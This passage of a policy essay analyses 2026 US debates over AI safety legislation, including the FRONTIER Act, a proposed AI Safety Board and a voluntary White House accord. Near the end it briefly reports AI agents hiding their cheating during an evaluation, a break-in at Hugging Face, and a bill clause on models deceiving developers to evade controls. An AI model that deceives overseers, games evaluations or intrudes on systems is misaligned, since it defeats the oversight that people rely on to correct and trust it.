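Johnson thought the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated. He argued that if AI companies believed they were moving too fast, they were free to slow down. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said at a press conference on September 15. In his view, the country would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on developing AI. Two days earlier, he had told CNN that Congress should not "smother American innovation" and spoken of a "partnership" with the companies.

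A good argument for this is that the companies know their models far better than the government does and can change a safety practice in a week, while an agency may need a year to change a rule. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax, also wanted to start with the industry. He suggested that companies work out their own rules and a certification scheme, perhaps like the international standards for quality management, and that lawmakers then put some of the rules into law. This would at least give Congress rules that companies had already tried.

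Johnson's argument is weaker on incentives. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so each may keep going even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Several company heads had called for slowing down days before he spoke, but competitors who agree among themselves to limit their output risk breaking competition law. A binding rule solves this problem, at least within the United States, because it applies to every company at once. Johnson was also arguing mostly against a moratorium, which the Senate negotiators, Hawley and Blumenthal, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had not proposed.

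Trump mixed his arguments with insults. In a post that Solender linked to, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He wrote that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced he would do nothing to stand in AI's way. He complained that Google wanted to build a large plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States, and predicted that AI and data centers would become the greatest engine of economic development in history. In another post, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies.

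His question about the industry's motives is fair, but it doesn't clearly help his case. If strict rules would ruin these companies, their willingness to ask for them is a reason to take the warnings seriously. The more suspicious explanation is that the companies expect weak rules that mainly burden smaller competitors, as Vice President Vance had suggested in Paris. That would be a reason to write the rules carefully and exempt small developers, which most of the bills did in some way.

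Trump was partly right about existing powers. The Commerce Department had used export law in June to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Paul Ohm later told Hawley's subcommittee that victims could already sue. But lawsuits come after the damage, and the June order was improvised, which should also worry people who distrust the government.

Competition with China remained the opponents' most serious argument. If the American lead was still about six months, as Jack Clark had estimated in 2025, a 45-day wait before each release would use up roughly a quarter of it. The wait would add less delay if government testers worked at the same time as the company's own, and more if they found a problem the company had to fix, though the delay would then have served its purpose.

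### Two events on September 29

On September 29, Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Under this procedure, a bill passes without a vote unless a senator objects. Cruz objected and blocked the bill, as he had done with Hawley's Section 230 bill in 2023.

The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner's bill would be more lenient on reporting than the FRONTIER Act, which has a general deadline of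 72 hours but does not require developers to give access to their models.

Warner had introduced a different bill earlier in the year. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), at least 21 days before releasing a model, developers would have to give the National Security Agency its weights and details of how it runs, with fines of at least $100,000 a day. The text from Sen. Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. That definition avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had finished and tested the model.

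Warner said he had pared down the September bill as far as possible. He argued that Congress should deal with safety first, because mistakes there could leave no chance to deal with jobs or liability later. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether anyone trusted companies heading toward "the biggest IPOs in human history" to regulate themselves when they could maximize their share price instead. His point holds even if the companies are honest, because a chief executive who sincerely wants to delay a model still has to explain the delay to investors. Andy Kim of New Jersey acknowledged that some companies had taken steps to address the risks and called the bill part of a comprehensive approach.

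Cruz replied that he shared the concerns but thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges", which was also part of his talks with Thune and Klobuchar. He wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

Cruz's procedural complaint was reasonable. The bill had no number, no committee had examined it, and a board that writes and enforces its own standards deserves more than an afternoon's debate. But Cruz chaired the committee that could have examined it, had cancelled a markup that summer, and was negotiating his own bill without publishing a text. Warner must have expected an objection. His request was useful mainly because it made a senator explain in public why the bill should not pass.

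That same day, Trump and several cabinet members had lunch at the White House with Johnson and a group of technology executives, including Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Afterward, Johnson promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel", but he did not commit to any legislation. When a reporter asked Trump why the executives could be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

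The president and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its main principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Johnson said the commitment included strong internal controls and layers of internal and external review. The signatories wrote that over time it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

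Hawley was not satisfied with this. In a Washington Post op-ed that day, he called for mandatory pre-release testing on national security grounds.

### Deadlines for a voluntary agreement

In December, the White House set deadlines for the commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. By December, the administration was calling the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was its new term for AI in general.

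Because the accord sets dates, anyone can check by January whether each company has an auditor. Safety witnesses had requested outside review since 2023, and the accord might deliver a version of it years before a law could. But the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first auditors may start work without knowing what they are supposed to measure. Amazon is not one of the six companies, although Bezos attended the lunch.

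The companies will also choose and pay the auditors, as they do under the Illinois law that Bullock criticized, and the auditors have no federal license that could be revoked. If an auditor finds a serious danger and the company releases the model anyway, the White House can complain or again use the powers it improvised in June.

The table compares the accord with the leading proposals in Congress. It shows the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

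| Proposal | Who tests or audits | Can the government block a release? | Penalties | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Energy Department, with outside testers where feasible | Only until the developer has taken part in testing | At least $1 million a day | Left alone |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Private auditors with a federal license | Yes, by emergency order of the commerce secretary | $10 million a day for breaking an order, with prison for willful violations | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
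| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | In dispute; commerce secretary could send auditors | Yes, but the company could go to court | Never made public before the talks stalled | Overrides state laws on certain catastrophic risks |
| AI Safety Board bill | New board in the Commerce Department | Developers must give access 45 days before release and meet the board's standards | Implied, because the standards are enforceable | Apparently left alone, which was one of Cruz's objections |
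| White House accord | Companies' own teams and the auditors they hire | No | None | No effect |

The two proposals that Republicans and Democrats negotiated around federal preemption, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft, would give the government the clearest power to stop a model, even though safety groups disliked both. That power seems to have been part of a trade, since Republicans who wanted to override state laws had to offer Democrats something substantial. Hawley and Blumenthal did not ask the states to give up anything, and their bill has no safety standard that a model could fail.

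### After the elections

In an October interview for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026), Schatz argued that Congress needed safety rules before something "horrifying" happened. He had already said that the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe occurred before the elections, and otherwise take up the subject in the lame-duck session.

The November elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs, so Cruz will no longer decide which AI bills get a markup in the Senate Commerce Committee. Cantwell is his most likely successor. Democrats will also choose most of the witnesses at every hearing. But they will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

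The result gave Democrats less reason to make a quick deal in the lame-duck session. A Democrat who disliked Cruz's terms in September could expect better ones by waiting a few weeks. Cruz had the opposite incentive, because his influence over the bill was about to shrink. Any unpassed bill expires when the new members take office on January 3, and its sponsors have to start again.

House members began preparing in November, and Lori Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act. According to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version would require companies to report incidents that include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a planned evaluation and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That wording could leave out some of the behavior Congress most wanted to hear about. OpenAI's agents hid their cheating during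 an evaluation, so the company could have argued that it did not have to report the concealment, although it probably would have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

Trahan's bargaining position had also changed. She had accepted preemption because a bill needed Republican support to move in a Republican House. From January, a Democratic leadership could bring her bill to the floor without that support. Dropping preemption might please the safety groups, but it would remove the main thing Jay Obernolte had wanted, and she might lose his support and that of the Republicans she would need in the Senate.

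Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah proposed an outline for a SAFE AI Act. An outline helps sponsors find out who might support a bill with less work than drafting a full one, and Maloy's participation showed that at least one more House Republican was willing to discuss federal safety rules. Hawley and Blumenthal had also started with a framework, in 2023, and took two years to turn part of it into a testing bill.

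Democrats also had to decide whether to create a House select committee on AI. Lieu had privately proposed in September that party leaders create one if they won the House, and the idea was still in dispute after they won. The idea has merit because members had taken testimony on AI since 2023 in committees responsible for the courts, commerce, science, energy, homeland security and China, and few of those committees stayed with the subject for long. A single bipartisan committee could hire technical staff, follow an incident like the Hugging Face attack from start to finish, and recall a company when its account changed.

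The existing committees have reasons to resist a new one on AI. Energy and Commerce is already responsible for the FRONTIER Act, and a new committee could take attention and staff away from it just as Democrats gained the power to move the bill. Select committees also usually lack the authority to send bills to the floor, and without it a committee on AI would probably produce more testimony than legislation. The same limit restricted what the China committee could do with the safety testimony it heard in 2025. The House can give a select committee more power, as it did in 2002, when a temporary one handled the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security.
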